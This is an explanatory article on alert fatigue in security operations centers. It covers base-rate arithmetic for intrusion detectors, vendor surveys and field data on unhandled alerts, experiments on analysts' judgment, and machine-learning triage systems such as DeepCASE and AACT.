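# Alert fatigue in security operations centers and machine-learning threat detection

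## Why rare attacks produce mostly false alerts

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that comes from handling many alerts, most of which need no action. In computer security, it affects the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Some organizations run their own SOC, and others pay an outside firm. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), the typical team has two to ten people, though the largest have hundreds. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit company MITRE, says that most organizations produce more data than their SOC can work through.

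Software therefore does the first sorting. An intrusion detection system (IDS) examines computer or network activity and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, describes several types. Network-based systems read the traffic passing a point such as a firewall, while host-based systems monitor one machine's logs, running programs and file changes. Some detectors match activity against signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Others use anomaly detection, which builds a model of normal behavior and flags departures from it.

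A large organization has many such tools, plus firewalls, antivirus programs and server logs, and nobody could read them all separately. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers their output in one place. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how this works. Collectors pull in the logs and alerts, and the SIEM converts them to a common format. Correlation rules then pick out events that are more suspicious together than individually, such as a string of failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. A match produces a prioritized alert, which a person then has to review.

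Junior analysts, known as "tier 1," do most of this first review, which is called triage. They either close the alert or escalate it to senior colleagues for deeper investigation. Often the activity behind the alert is real but harmless. For example, a company's own scheduled vulnerability scan looks much like an intruder probing for weaknesses, and the rule that detects it has worked as written. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed call this a benign trigger and distinguish it from a false alarm, in which no security-related event happened. Recognizing a benign trigger requires local knowledge, which takes time to look up.

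Definitions of alert fatigue differ. Australian government guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), describes it as a team missing real incidents, or responding to them late, amid a high volume of false positives. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three measures: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue emerges once any of these passes the limit that a site can tolerate. This definition is broad enough to include a SOC whose analysts are fresh and accurate but too few.

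According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a newly bought detector flagged the intruders' malware during the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, and a SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. They suggest only that the team may have been skeptical of the alert, so blaming fatigue would be a guess.

There are two opposed views of machine learning as a remedy for alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues argue that it reduces the burden on analysts because models can learn from past alerts which patterns are harmless, link scattered alerts into a single attack, and summarize incidents. The opposing view is that it mostly moves the burden elsewhere. A model that closes alerts will sometimes close the wrong ones, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review,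 so the attack continues unseen. A model that escalates freely to avoid this mistake returns the work to the analysts. Much of this dispute depends on evidence, but some of it depends on arithmetic that constrains every detector, whether people wrote its rules or a machine learned them.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999) worked out that arithmetic in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that comes out positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who do not. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

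If a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people and a test for it is 99% accurate for both ill and healthy people, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. In a population of a million, 100 people are ill and 99 of them test positive. About 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. So only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct. This often surprises people (Axelsson includes himself) because they intuitively ignore the base rate, here 1 in 10,000. This error is called the base-rate fallacy.

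Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alert. P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that belong to an attack. P(A | I) is the detection rate, the share of attack events that raise an alert. P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that raise one. The probability that an alert is real is then:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

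Axelsson calls this quantity the Bayesian detection rate. The commoner word is precision.

He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, generating 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, a figure he took from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. To count alerts, he grouped the records in tens, so the detector classifies 100,000 "events" a day, two of which are intrusions.

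Take a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. On an average day it raises two real alerts and one false one, for a precision of 67%. (The 1999 text has "0.66%" at this point, a slip, since the same sentence speaks of two thirds of all alarms.) With a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, precision is 58%. Now let the false-positive rate rise to 1 in 1,000. That still sounds strict, because 99.9% of harmless events pass without an alert. But it means 100 false alerts a day against at most two real ones, and precision drops to 2%. The same formula fills in the cases around these:

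| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Precision if detection rate is 1.0 | Precision if detection rate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Moving between the two right-hand columns changes little, and moving down a row changes a great deal. The reason is easier to see if the theorem is rearranged as a ratio:

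real alerts / false alerts = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [detection rate / false-positive rate]

The detection rate cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 0.7 can improve the ratio of true to false alerts by a factor of at most 1.43. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves that ratio a hundredfold. The two rates also rise together, because a looser signature catches more variants of an attack and more harmless activity. If a change raises the detection rate from 0.7 to 0.9 but also raises the false-positive rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, precision falls from 58% to 15%.

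Axelsson also used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an event is harmless when the detector raises no alert. That probability is near 1 whatever the detection rate, because nearly all events are harmless. A detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of events correctly. For this reason, Erbacher's 2022 US Army Research Laboratory report, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects overall accuracy as a measure of detectors.

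### The false-positive rate is not the share of alerts that are false

In the 1-in-1,000 case, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, yet 98% of the alerts are false. The figures differ because the first is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, while the second is the share of alerts that harmless events trigger. A vendor who quotes the first figure and an analyst who complains about the second may be describing the same product.

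The literature adds to this confusion. Erbacher collected definitions of "false alarm rate" from published papers and found that some authors mean the false-positive rate, some mean the share of alerts that are false, and some mean the share of attacks that the detector missed, even though a missed attack raises no alarm. He also found a review that compared these figures across papers as though they measured the same thing. Even Axelsson, who defines the false alarm rate as the false-positive rate, then writes of "a 50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms, where he can only mean that half of the alarms are false.

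### What Axelsson proved and what he assumed

The proof shows that the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate together determine a detector's precision, however the detector is designed. Everything else in the argument is an estimate or a belief, and Axelsson openly acknowledges this for most of it.

He calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them, but his conclusion holds even if the traffic figures are off by a fair amount. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a detector that caught every intrusion but had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a precision of only 17%. Later data from a working SOC do not suggest that he was too pessimistic. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) that linked about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks.

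The base rate depends on the unit being counted. Axelsson stipulates that ten audit records make an event, and concedes that he has "somewhat skirted the issue". Suppose a detector judged each user's whole day instead. With 24 users, two of them under attack, the base rate would be 1 in 12, and a detection rate of 0.7 with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would give a precision of 86%. But each user's day contains about 4,000 of Axelsson's events. If the detector raises an alert on any suspicious event, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 per day requires one of roughly 1 in 400,000 per event, which is stricter than what he asked for. A larger unit helps only when the detector assesses the day's evidence as a whole.

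Erbacher instead counted packets, the small units in which networks carry data. He started from 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and assumed that 0.37% of them raise a false alert, which is close to the best published rate he found for such detectors. That produces about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If each analyst handles twelve alerts an hour, the SOC would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher meant this to show that error rates researchers report as low are useless in practice. The calculation does show this for a detector that judges packets one by one, but it is a poor guide to staffing for other kinds of detectors. He acknowledges that counting by session (a whole exchange between two machines) is less problematic, and that software could remove repeated alerts before anyone sees them.

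Axelsson also treats intrusion as a yes-or-no matter, though he notes that intrusions differ in kind and that some are harder to detect than others. Precision depends on what counts as a real alert. Axelsson's two daily intrusions are attempts, so an alert on a failed attack still counts as correct. A SOC that cares only about successful break-ins has a lower base rate and gets lower precision from the same detector. Scoring benign triggers as correct alerts, by contrast, gives far higher reported precision than scoring them as false ones. Moosmann and colleagues observe that the field has no universally recognized definition of a false alarm.

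Axelsson assumed a single security officer, probably with other duties, and believed that low precision would quickly "teach" this officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. In 1999 he offered little support for this belief beyond a US Marine Corps sabotage manual from the 1940s, which he cited for the old advice to get around an electronic alarm in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards lax. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of 2000, corrected the misprinted percentage and added a section on operators. Axelsson acknowledged there that nobody had run experiments on the question in intrusion detection; experiments with security alerts came later. He cited studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which seemed to indicate that most operators lose faith in a device well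 before half of its alarms are false. He also changed his 1999 statement that the officer would learn to "safely" ignore the alarms, replacing the word with "(un)safely".

He was more careful in the journal version than in the original about whether any detector could meet his standard. In 1999 he doubted that even rule-based detection could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of intrusions. By 2000 he could compare that standard with published test results. The anomaly detectors in one study had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. But two other methods, tested on recorded program activity that came mostly from live systems, came close to the target, as did the best signature detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency. He had reservations about the DARPA result because the traffic was simulated and he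 suspected that the harmless background hardly varied between training and test. Detection rates in that evaluation also fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. He closed by saying that proving detectors cannot reach the standard would take as much work as showing that they can.

He was less hopeful about the future. Faster computers produce more audit data, and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly, so the base rate should fall. If the installation wrote ten times as many records and still suffered two intrusions of the same size, the perfect detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would drop from 67% precision to 17%. The base rate would stop being a problem only if intrusions made up "say 30% or more" of activity, and an installation in that state would have more serious problems than false alerts. The prediction assumes that the extra records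 come from extra harmless activity. If a machine instead logs everything in finer detail, each attack also produces more records, and the base rate may not fall.

Two decades after Axelsson wrote, Erbacher judged that the best false-positive figures for detectors that do not rely on signatures had improved about tenfold, while the volume of data had grown by much more. He also objected that nobody validates the common counterargument that most false alerts are so obviously harmless that an analyst can dismiss them at a glance during triage. He said researchers report how many false positives their detectors produce but seldom examine what those false positives are. If the counterargument were true, low precision would be much less of a problem than the table suggests.

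## How many alerts go unhandled, and what they do to analysts

SOCs rarely publish their alert logs, so most figures for unhandled alerts come from surveys, many of them funded by companies that sell a remedy. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 IT and security practitioners in North America and announced the results in *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (Crogl, 2026). Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and security decision-makers worldwide, and the news site Techzine reported its alert figures. Prophet Security, which sells AI agents for SOC work, runs a yearly survey. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) summarizes the 2025 edition, which had nearly 300 respondents. *Security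 Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) covers the next edition, which had 250.

| Sponsor and year | Alerts per day | Share left unhandled | "Handled" means | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crogl, 2026 | 4,330 | 63% | detected and investigated | Crogl |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 2,992 | 63% | addressed | Techzine |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 960 | 40% | investigated | Kohgadai |
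| Prophet Security, 2026 | over 500 at more than a quarter of organizations | 28% | investigated | Expert Insights |

### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the spread comes from organization size. In Prophet's 2025 data, the average was 960 alerts a day overall but 3,181 at companies with 20,000 or more employees, so a sample with more large firms will give a higher average. Respondents may also be counting different things. SOC staff told Alahmadi and colleagues that individual tools produce "alerts" and the SIEM produces "alarms", so two people at the same SOC could give very different totals depending on which they counted.

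The word "investigated" is used just as loosely. Prophet's respondents put the average investigation at 75 minutes, according to Expert Insights. At that rate, a SOC that received 500 alerts a day and investigated 72% of them would need 450 hours of work a day, or 56 people on eight-hour shifts. The typical SOC has two to ten people, so either software does most of the investigating or respondents are counting a quick look as an investigation.

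The trends are also hard to interpret. Prophet's unhandled share fell from 40% to 28% in a year, but the two samples were small and made up of different people, so SOCs may not have improved. Respondents to an earlier Vectra survey, which BetaNews covered in *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it*, reported 4,484 alerts a day and said analysts could not deal with 67% of them. If the survey figures are accurate, teams handled about 1,480 alerts a day then and handle about 1,110 now. If analysts' capacity were the limit and had stayed the same, the drop in volume should have cut the unhandled share to about 50%, but it barely changed. Capacity may have shrunk, or respondents who had never counted their unhandled alerts may have guessed "about two-thirds" because they felt overloaded.

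None of these sponsors has an interest in a low figure. Their figures may still be accurate, but surveys with a wider focus give alerts less prominence. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, also accepts vendor sponsorship (the software company Elastic sponsored its 2025 SOC survey), but *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports neither a daily alert count nor the share of alerts that go unhandled. The top challenge it reports is a lack of skilled staff. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025* (2025), 59% of respondents listed maintaining tools as a source of inefficiency, 51% listed poor integration between tools, and 47% listed alerting issues.

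The harm from unhandled alerts depends on how many of them are real threats. Expert Insights reports that 60% of Prophet's 2026 respondents said an alert nobody investigated had later become a material incident, but this doesn't measure how often ignored alerts become incidents. Intezer, which sells automated triage, has tried to estimate that rate from its own customers' alerts. Its *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts, which it translates into about 50 missed threats a year at an organization with 450,000 alerts. If 50 is 1% of that organization's incidents, it has about 5,000 incidents a year, or one for every 90 alerts. That is much higher than the best public measurement.

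### Four years of alerts at one SOC

Yang and colleagues obtained the logs of the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The SOC's nine staff protect thousands of servers with more than 17,000 active users. The logs hold 115.6 million alerts that Zeek, an open-source network monitor, raised between April 2018 and July 2022. Until August 2020 the average was about 134,000 alerts a day, partly because a botnet was scanning the network heavily in 2018. From December 2020, when the SOC had better-tuned rules, the average was about 25,000. By then a router was also automatically blocking some offending addresses, which handled 45% of the alerts. That left nearly 13,800 a day, or about 1,500 for each member of staff.

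This small SOC therefore had several times as many alerts as the average company in any of the vendors' surveys, which again shows how much the totals depend on what is counted as one alert. Zeek had already merged many alerts. For example, it recorded only one if an outsider scanned 200 machines. When the researchers undid this merging to find out which machines the attackers had targeted, the total rose from 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million.

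They then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause. About 49% were benign triggers, 24% remained unexplained, and 27% were attack attempts, meaning real attacks that failed to compromise anything. Nearly all of the attempts were scans. Only 1,114 alerts, or about one in 13,000, came from true attacks, which the researchers define as those that compromised a system or caused damage.

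Even this figure depends almost entirely on one intrusion. At 03:42 on November 10, 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account that had no password. Zeek raised no alert about the break-in itself. Two minutes later, the hijacked server began scanning machines elsewhere on the internet and guessing passwords. The incident eventually produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts, and the other two true attacks in the period produced the other 13. The share of true alerts would have been roughly a hundred times smaller if the intruder had been quieter.

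An analyst noticed the hijacked server at 07:11 and cut it off. A typical machine on that network averaged 0.14 alerts in four hours, so one with 1,100 should have stood out, yet nearly three and a half hours passed before anyone noticed. Fatigue could explain the delay, but so could the time of day. The SOC has fewer people working at night, and across its 20 years of incident reports, discoveries peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

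Of the 11 true attacks between 2018 and 2022, four triggered no relevant network alert, so even perfect triage of the Zeek alerts would have missed them. In all four, the intruder used someone's existing account, for example to copy a small amount of data or send a few phishing emails. Account holders noticed two of the attacks, and other people or tools caught the rest.

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. A supercomputing center lets outside scientists connect from anywhere, so its traffic looks more unusual than a bank's. The data leave out alerts from software on individual machines, which are the most common trigger for a SOC's response in SANS surveys. The unexplained quarter may contain attacks that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues counted the alerts the monitor raised, not the ones analysts opened, so their data cannot confirm or refute the vendors' figures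 for unhandled alerts.

### The dispute over "false positives"

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, and most did not consider false positives a major issue, even though so few alerts matter. The paper is inconsistent about the number. According to its introduction, none of the 18 considered false positives a major issue, but its results section reports that 15 of the 18 said they were not one. Either way, far more of them complained about being unable to see all the devices on their own networks than about false positives.

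Other surveys suggest the opposite. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% in 2024. When Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed.

Alahmadi and colleagues tried to resolve the contradiction by interviewing 21 people at seven SOCs. The "99%" in their paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of how many alarms are false positives. They concluded that most of these false positives are benign triggers. One interviewee described signatures that correctly flag outdated versions of Java at companies that have a great many of them. If so, Kokulu's interviewees could be untroubled by false positives, in the narrow sense of a tool's mistakes, and still have far too many alerts.

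This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit Kokulu's paper very well. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system flags as malicious, which includes many benign triggers. One of their managers said the rate rises when employees do things they should not, which is not really a tool error. A simpler explanation is that these SOCs had the problem under control. All the participants corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and another manager described "a pretty good cycle for tuning", so they may not have called false positives a major issue.

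It can also be hard to tell a benign trigger from a false alarm. One of Alahmadi's interviewees had a customer that sells furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to insert through websites, so every sale set off an alarm. This counts as a benign trigger because the signature matched the words it was written to match, but the signature was so crude that "false alarm" seems just as fair. In Yang's data, more than a third of the benign triggers were notices that logging had failed, which are not security events.

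Still, the distinction matters for the remedy, because a better signature cannot supply local knowledge. Analysts at one SOC spent time investigating a flood of unusual traffic from a newly installed security tool that nobody had told them about. The networking team at the next desk didn't know about it either. The need for local knowledge is also relevant to Erbacher's complaint that nobody checks whether false alerts are easy to dismiss. Yang and colleagues could filter out the logging failures automatically, but for others they needed two of the SOC's analysts to list exempt machines or ask users and administrators what was going on.

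### Does fatigue explain the Target breach?

The 2013 breach at Target is the standard example of an alert that nobody acted on. Alahmadi and colleagues write that the $1.6 million detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. They explain that this was a common choice because SOCs that see many false positives do not trust a tool to act alone.

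Alert fatigue is an awkward explanation for the Target case. It would probably do the most harm when analysts first go through the raw alerts, and at Target that step worked. The staff in Minneapolis failed to act on an alert that colleagues had already picked out for them. They may have been overloaded too, or used to pointless escalations, but checking this would require knowing how many escalations they received that week and what they did with the others. Kokulu and colleagues write only that the main SOC did nothing further "for unknown reasons".

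### What false alarms do to judgment

Experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a breach. For *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 volunteers through student mailing lists, security courses and the IT security office at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They excluded one person's data. Each participant played a junior analyst and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A guide explained how to spot innocent causes, such as a VPN that hides the user's location. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% (43 of 50) were false for the other.

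| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated (median) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true (median) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Share of all decisions that were correct (mean) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Minutes on the task (median) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Most of the drop in precision from 0.80 to 0.33 comes from the larger share of false alarms, as in Axelsson's arithmetic, rather than from worse judgment. (The abstract calls precision "47% lower", but the fall is 47 percentage points, or 59%.) On average, participants in the 50% group escalated 78% of true alarms, and their overall correctness implies that they also escalated about 28% of false ones. If they had faced seven true and 43 false alarms, the same rates would have led them to escalate about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones, for a precision of 0.31, close to the median of 0.33 in the group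 that did face this mix. That group made no more mistakes than the 50% group. Layman and Roden suggest that a 50% rate "would yield significant improvements in analyst accuracy". It would save senior analysts a lot of wasted work, but the experiment gives no sign that junior analysts would judge alarms any better.

The extra time may have a similar cause. Participants took an average of 15.6 seconds per alarm in one group and 21.4 in the other. If a false alarm took about 24 seconds to rule out and a true one about 8 to recognize, the groups' different shares of false alarms would be enough to produce both averages. Layman and Roden did not compare the two kinds of alarm, but they published the data needed to do so.

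The difference in missed attacks between the groups was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that there was no effect. There were only seven true alarms, so a single miss lowered a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points, and the mean rate was lower in the 86% group, at 0.69 against 0.78. Layman and Roden point out that in an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people looked for malicious emails, detection fell only when 99% of the messages were harmless. That proportion is closer to conditions in a SOC.

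Another study they cite comes closer to isolating judgment. Dutt and colleagues trained people on sets of alerts in which either 52% or 12% were real, then tested everyone on the same set, in which 32% were real. Those who had trained on the 52% set caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Because both groups took the same test, the proportion of real alerts in it cannot explain the difference. Analysts who rarely see an attack may never learn to recognize one properly, which is a separate problem from fatigue.

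Neither experiment shows whether analysts learn to ignore alarms, as Axelsson believed they would. Layman and Roden never told their participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right, so they could not learn from experience that most alarms were false. If anything, participants tended to take doubtful alarms seriously. One in the 86% group admitted escalating doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". In experiments outside security that Layman and Roden cite, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it about that often. If this held at the precision of a real SOC, analysts would ignore almost every alarm. But a 20-minute task is weak evidence of how analysts behave at the end of a twelve-hour shift, let alone in their third year on the job.

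### Burnout

Participants in the experiment also rated their workload, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure, including frustration. This is not surprising, because burnout develops over months. The evidence on burnout comes from research inside SOCs. Sundaramurthy and colleagues studied SOCs at educational institutions as anthropologists and published a model of analyst burnout in 2015. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, burnout in this model results from management problems, such as the way managers assess performance. Alahmadi and colleagues believe that false positives also cause burnout. Their interviewees described validating alarms as tedious, but they did not measure the effect of this work on burnout.

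The two causes are hard to separate. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which gives even a well-rested analyst a reason to close alerts too quickly. At firms that monitor other companies' networks, by contrast, analysts escalate almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or incurring a fine, which passes the work on to the customer. An outsider could easily mistake either behavior for fatigue, when managers or contracts are the cause.

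Newer surveys deal with retention instead of burnout. In Crowley's 2025 survey, 62% of respondents said their organization was not doing enough to keep its best people, and the most common stay in a SOC was three to five years. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 security leaders. Among the leaders, 59% said management pays close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, but only 32% of the practitioners agreed. Asked for the most effective way to keep staff, 26% of respondents chose meaningful work, 24% career progression and 14% money. Alert load could easily matter here, since few people would find meaning in closing repetitive alerts. Seventy percent of respondents also said their SOC reports the number of incidents it handles, which has been the most common metric in all ten years of the survey. Neither SANS survey compared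 SOCs with heavy and light alert loads, so neither can separate the effect of alert load on retention from the effect of management.

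## The case that machine learning reduces the burden

Machine learning could reduce analysts' workload because most alerts resemble ones they have already handled. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, analyzed six months of alerts at Sophos, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. The 1.2 million alerts fell into about 4,000 categories, an average of 300 per category. If analysts have closed the last 299 alerts in a category as harmless, a model can make a good guess about the next one.

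Reading alerts in context also helps. In *DEEPCASE* (2022), van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues describe someone who follows a link in a phishing email and infects their computer. Detectors may report four things: a link to a recently registered website, a download secured by a certificate that no outside authority has vouched for, a compressed program, and regular contact with an outside server. Each has an innocent explanation, such as a startup's new site or an application checking for updates, but all four in a row on one machine are much harder to explain. A SIEM catches such a sequence only if someone has written a correlation rule for it, whereas a model can learn it from past events.

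A model that sorts existing alerts also works with a higher base rate than one that searches all events. Axelsson's detector had to find two intrusions among 100,000 events. At Sophos, about 13.5% of the alerts left after automated deduplication and filtering were investigated. A triage system that escalated 90% of the investigated alerts and 10% of the others would have a precision of 58%. With the same two rates, Axelsson's detector would have a precision of about 0.02%. Not every SOC's queue has such a high share of alerts worth investigating. In the logs that Yang and colleagues studied, only one alert in 13,000 came from a true attack, although an alert can be worth investigating without being an attack.

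Ndichu and colleagues make the academic case for this view, and vendors make a bolder one. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, calls its goal "Alert Zero". In SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026), Elastic's head of security, Mike Nichols, describes a queue containing only validated attacks and compares today's analysts to detectives who spend all day writing traffic tickets. Elastic's own guide, *Journey to AlertZero*, is more modest, saying that the queue will not stay empty and that people will still review some alerts. Automatic closing is off by default, and the guide advises customers to monitor wrongly closed attacks more closely than the shrinking queue.

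Elastic's own SOC uses LLM agents, large language models that can search logs and use tools over several steps before giving a verdict. According to Musquez, an automation engineer at the company, the accuracy of its AI triage rose from 60% to 92% with agents that read investigation guides and analysts' reasons for closing past cases. Erbacher's objection to overall accuracy applies here too. Elastic sells this approach, but its SOC lets AI close only 12% of cases on its own, which suggests that the company is cautious with it.

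### DeepCASE: labeling groups of alerts

DeepCASE, the system that van Ede and colleagues built, lets an analyst make one decision about many similar events. It works in five steps:

1. For each event, DeepCASE collects up to ten earlier events from the same device, going back no more than a day. These form the event's context.
2. A neural network tries to predict the event from its context. The event has already happened, so the prediction itself has no use. What matters is the network's "attention", a set of weights that indicate which earlier events it relied on.
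3. A clustering algorithm groups sequences with similar contexts and weights.
4. An analyst inspects about ten sequences from each group and labels the whole group.
5. DeepCASE gives new sequences the label of the group they match. It leaves a sequence to an analyst if the network could not predict the event or no known group is close enough.

The researchers tested it on five months of recorded events from 20 organizations. It filtered out 86.72% of events automatically and reduced analysts' manual work by 90.53%. The second figure is presumably higher because analysts also handled many of the remaining events in groups.

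DeepCASE underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases, but most cases were harmless, so the share of attacks it underestimated could be higher. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), a later study of DeepCASE, reports that the dataset contained 10.5 million alerts, of which 45,100 were attacks. If "cases" means all the alerts, 0.001% is 105. Even if all 105 were attacks, DeepCASE would have underestimated only about 0.2% of the attacks, still an excellent result. The later study also notes that nobody had previously checked whether the attention weights correctly explain DeepCASE's classifications. This matters because analysts see those weights when they decide how to label a group.

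### AACT: learning from recent decisions

AACT, which Sophos uses in its own SOC, needs no separate labeling. It learns from the decisions that analysts make in their normal work. It first assigns each alert to a category, using the detector and rule that produced it or, for many alerts from other companies' tools, the alert's title with any user names removed. It then calculates features from what analysts did with similar alerts. The most important one is:

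investigation rate = alerts in this category that analysts investigated / alerts in this category that analysts resolved

AACT calculates this rate over the past day, week and month, for the individual customer and for all customers together. It calculates a similar rate for each user, machine or program in the alert and keeps the highest. If analysts have just investigated several alerts about an account, the next alert about it gets a higher score, even if its category is usually harmless. Other features include the share of similar alerts that analysts labeled malicious and the time since the customer's last alert of this kind.

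A model then combines the features into a score that estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold. It ranks the others and sends them to analysts with the main reasons for each score.

AACT includes analysts' new decisions in its calculation within five minutes, so it can react to a new attack without retraining. For example, an internet address may be harmless one month and part of an attack the next. AACT uses only the address's recent record, whereas a model that had memorized the address would be out of date.

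In tests on past alerts, a threshold of 0.5 would have missed 22% of the alerts that analysts investigated. A stricter threshold reduced the miss rate to 1.5% but closed only 34% of the alerts. The test alerts were harder than average because the live system had already closed 728,834 of the original 1.2 million. If those are included, the total reduction is 74%.

### What AACT's mistakes cost

In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, or 1.9 million. If analysts had spent just one minute on each closed alert, the work would have taken about 31,500 hours, or six months for 30 full-time analysts. Turcotte and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.36%.

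To measure the misses, Sophos had people triage a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. The sample overrepresented rare categories so that common alerts would not crowd them out. This is much better than assuming that every closed alert was harmless, but the paper's account of the live system does not give the sample size or the method used to convert the results into an overall rate.

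If 13.5% of the live alerts deserved investigation, as in the study's data, there were about 418,500 such alerts. At a miss rate of 1.36%, AACT would have wrongly closed about 5,700 of them, or 31 a day across all customers. That is roughly one in every 330 alerts it closed. This estimate uses the paper's definition of a miss rate, the share of alerts worth investigating that the system closes. If the 1.36% is instead the share of sampled closures that turned out to be wrong, the total would be about 25,700, or 141 a day. Either figure could fit the paper's statement that AACT wrongly closed less than one alert per customer per week, depending on how many customers Sophos had.

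When AACT misses an alert, an analyst may still discover the attack through another, since the study's investigations contained about five alerts each. Turcotte and colleagues found that, in all but two cases, the events behind the missed alerts had also produced alerts that AACT handled correctly. Both exceptions stemmed from alerts that analysts had mislabeled, which is a risk for any system that learns from their decisions. However, the two cases include only misses that were discovered. Because five is an average, some attacks may also produce only one alert, and if AACT misses it, no other alert would reveal the attack.

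Supporters of automation can reply that analysts miss more without it. In the vendor surveys, between 28% and 63% of alerts went unhandled. A SOC that ignored 40% of its alerts at random would miss about 40% of those worth investigating. Analysts don't choose at random, so they should miss fewer, but they would have to choose very well to match AACT's miss rate of 1.36%. Sophos's experts accepted that rate partly because they expect people to make more mistakes as their queues grow. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how many attacks the analysts missed before AACT.

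### A test on public data

Turcotte and colleagues also compared AACT with DeepCASE on 2.7 million public alerts from eight simulated networks under staged attack. As a baseline, they used only the share of earlier alerts in the same category that were malicious.

| Method | Alerts removed from the queue | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| AACT | 95% | 9% |
| DeepCASE | 90% | 33% |
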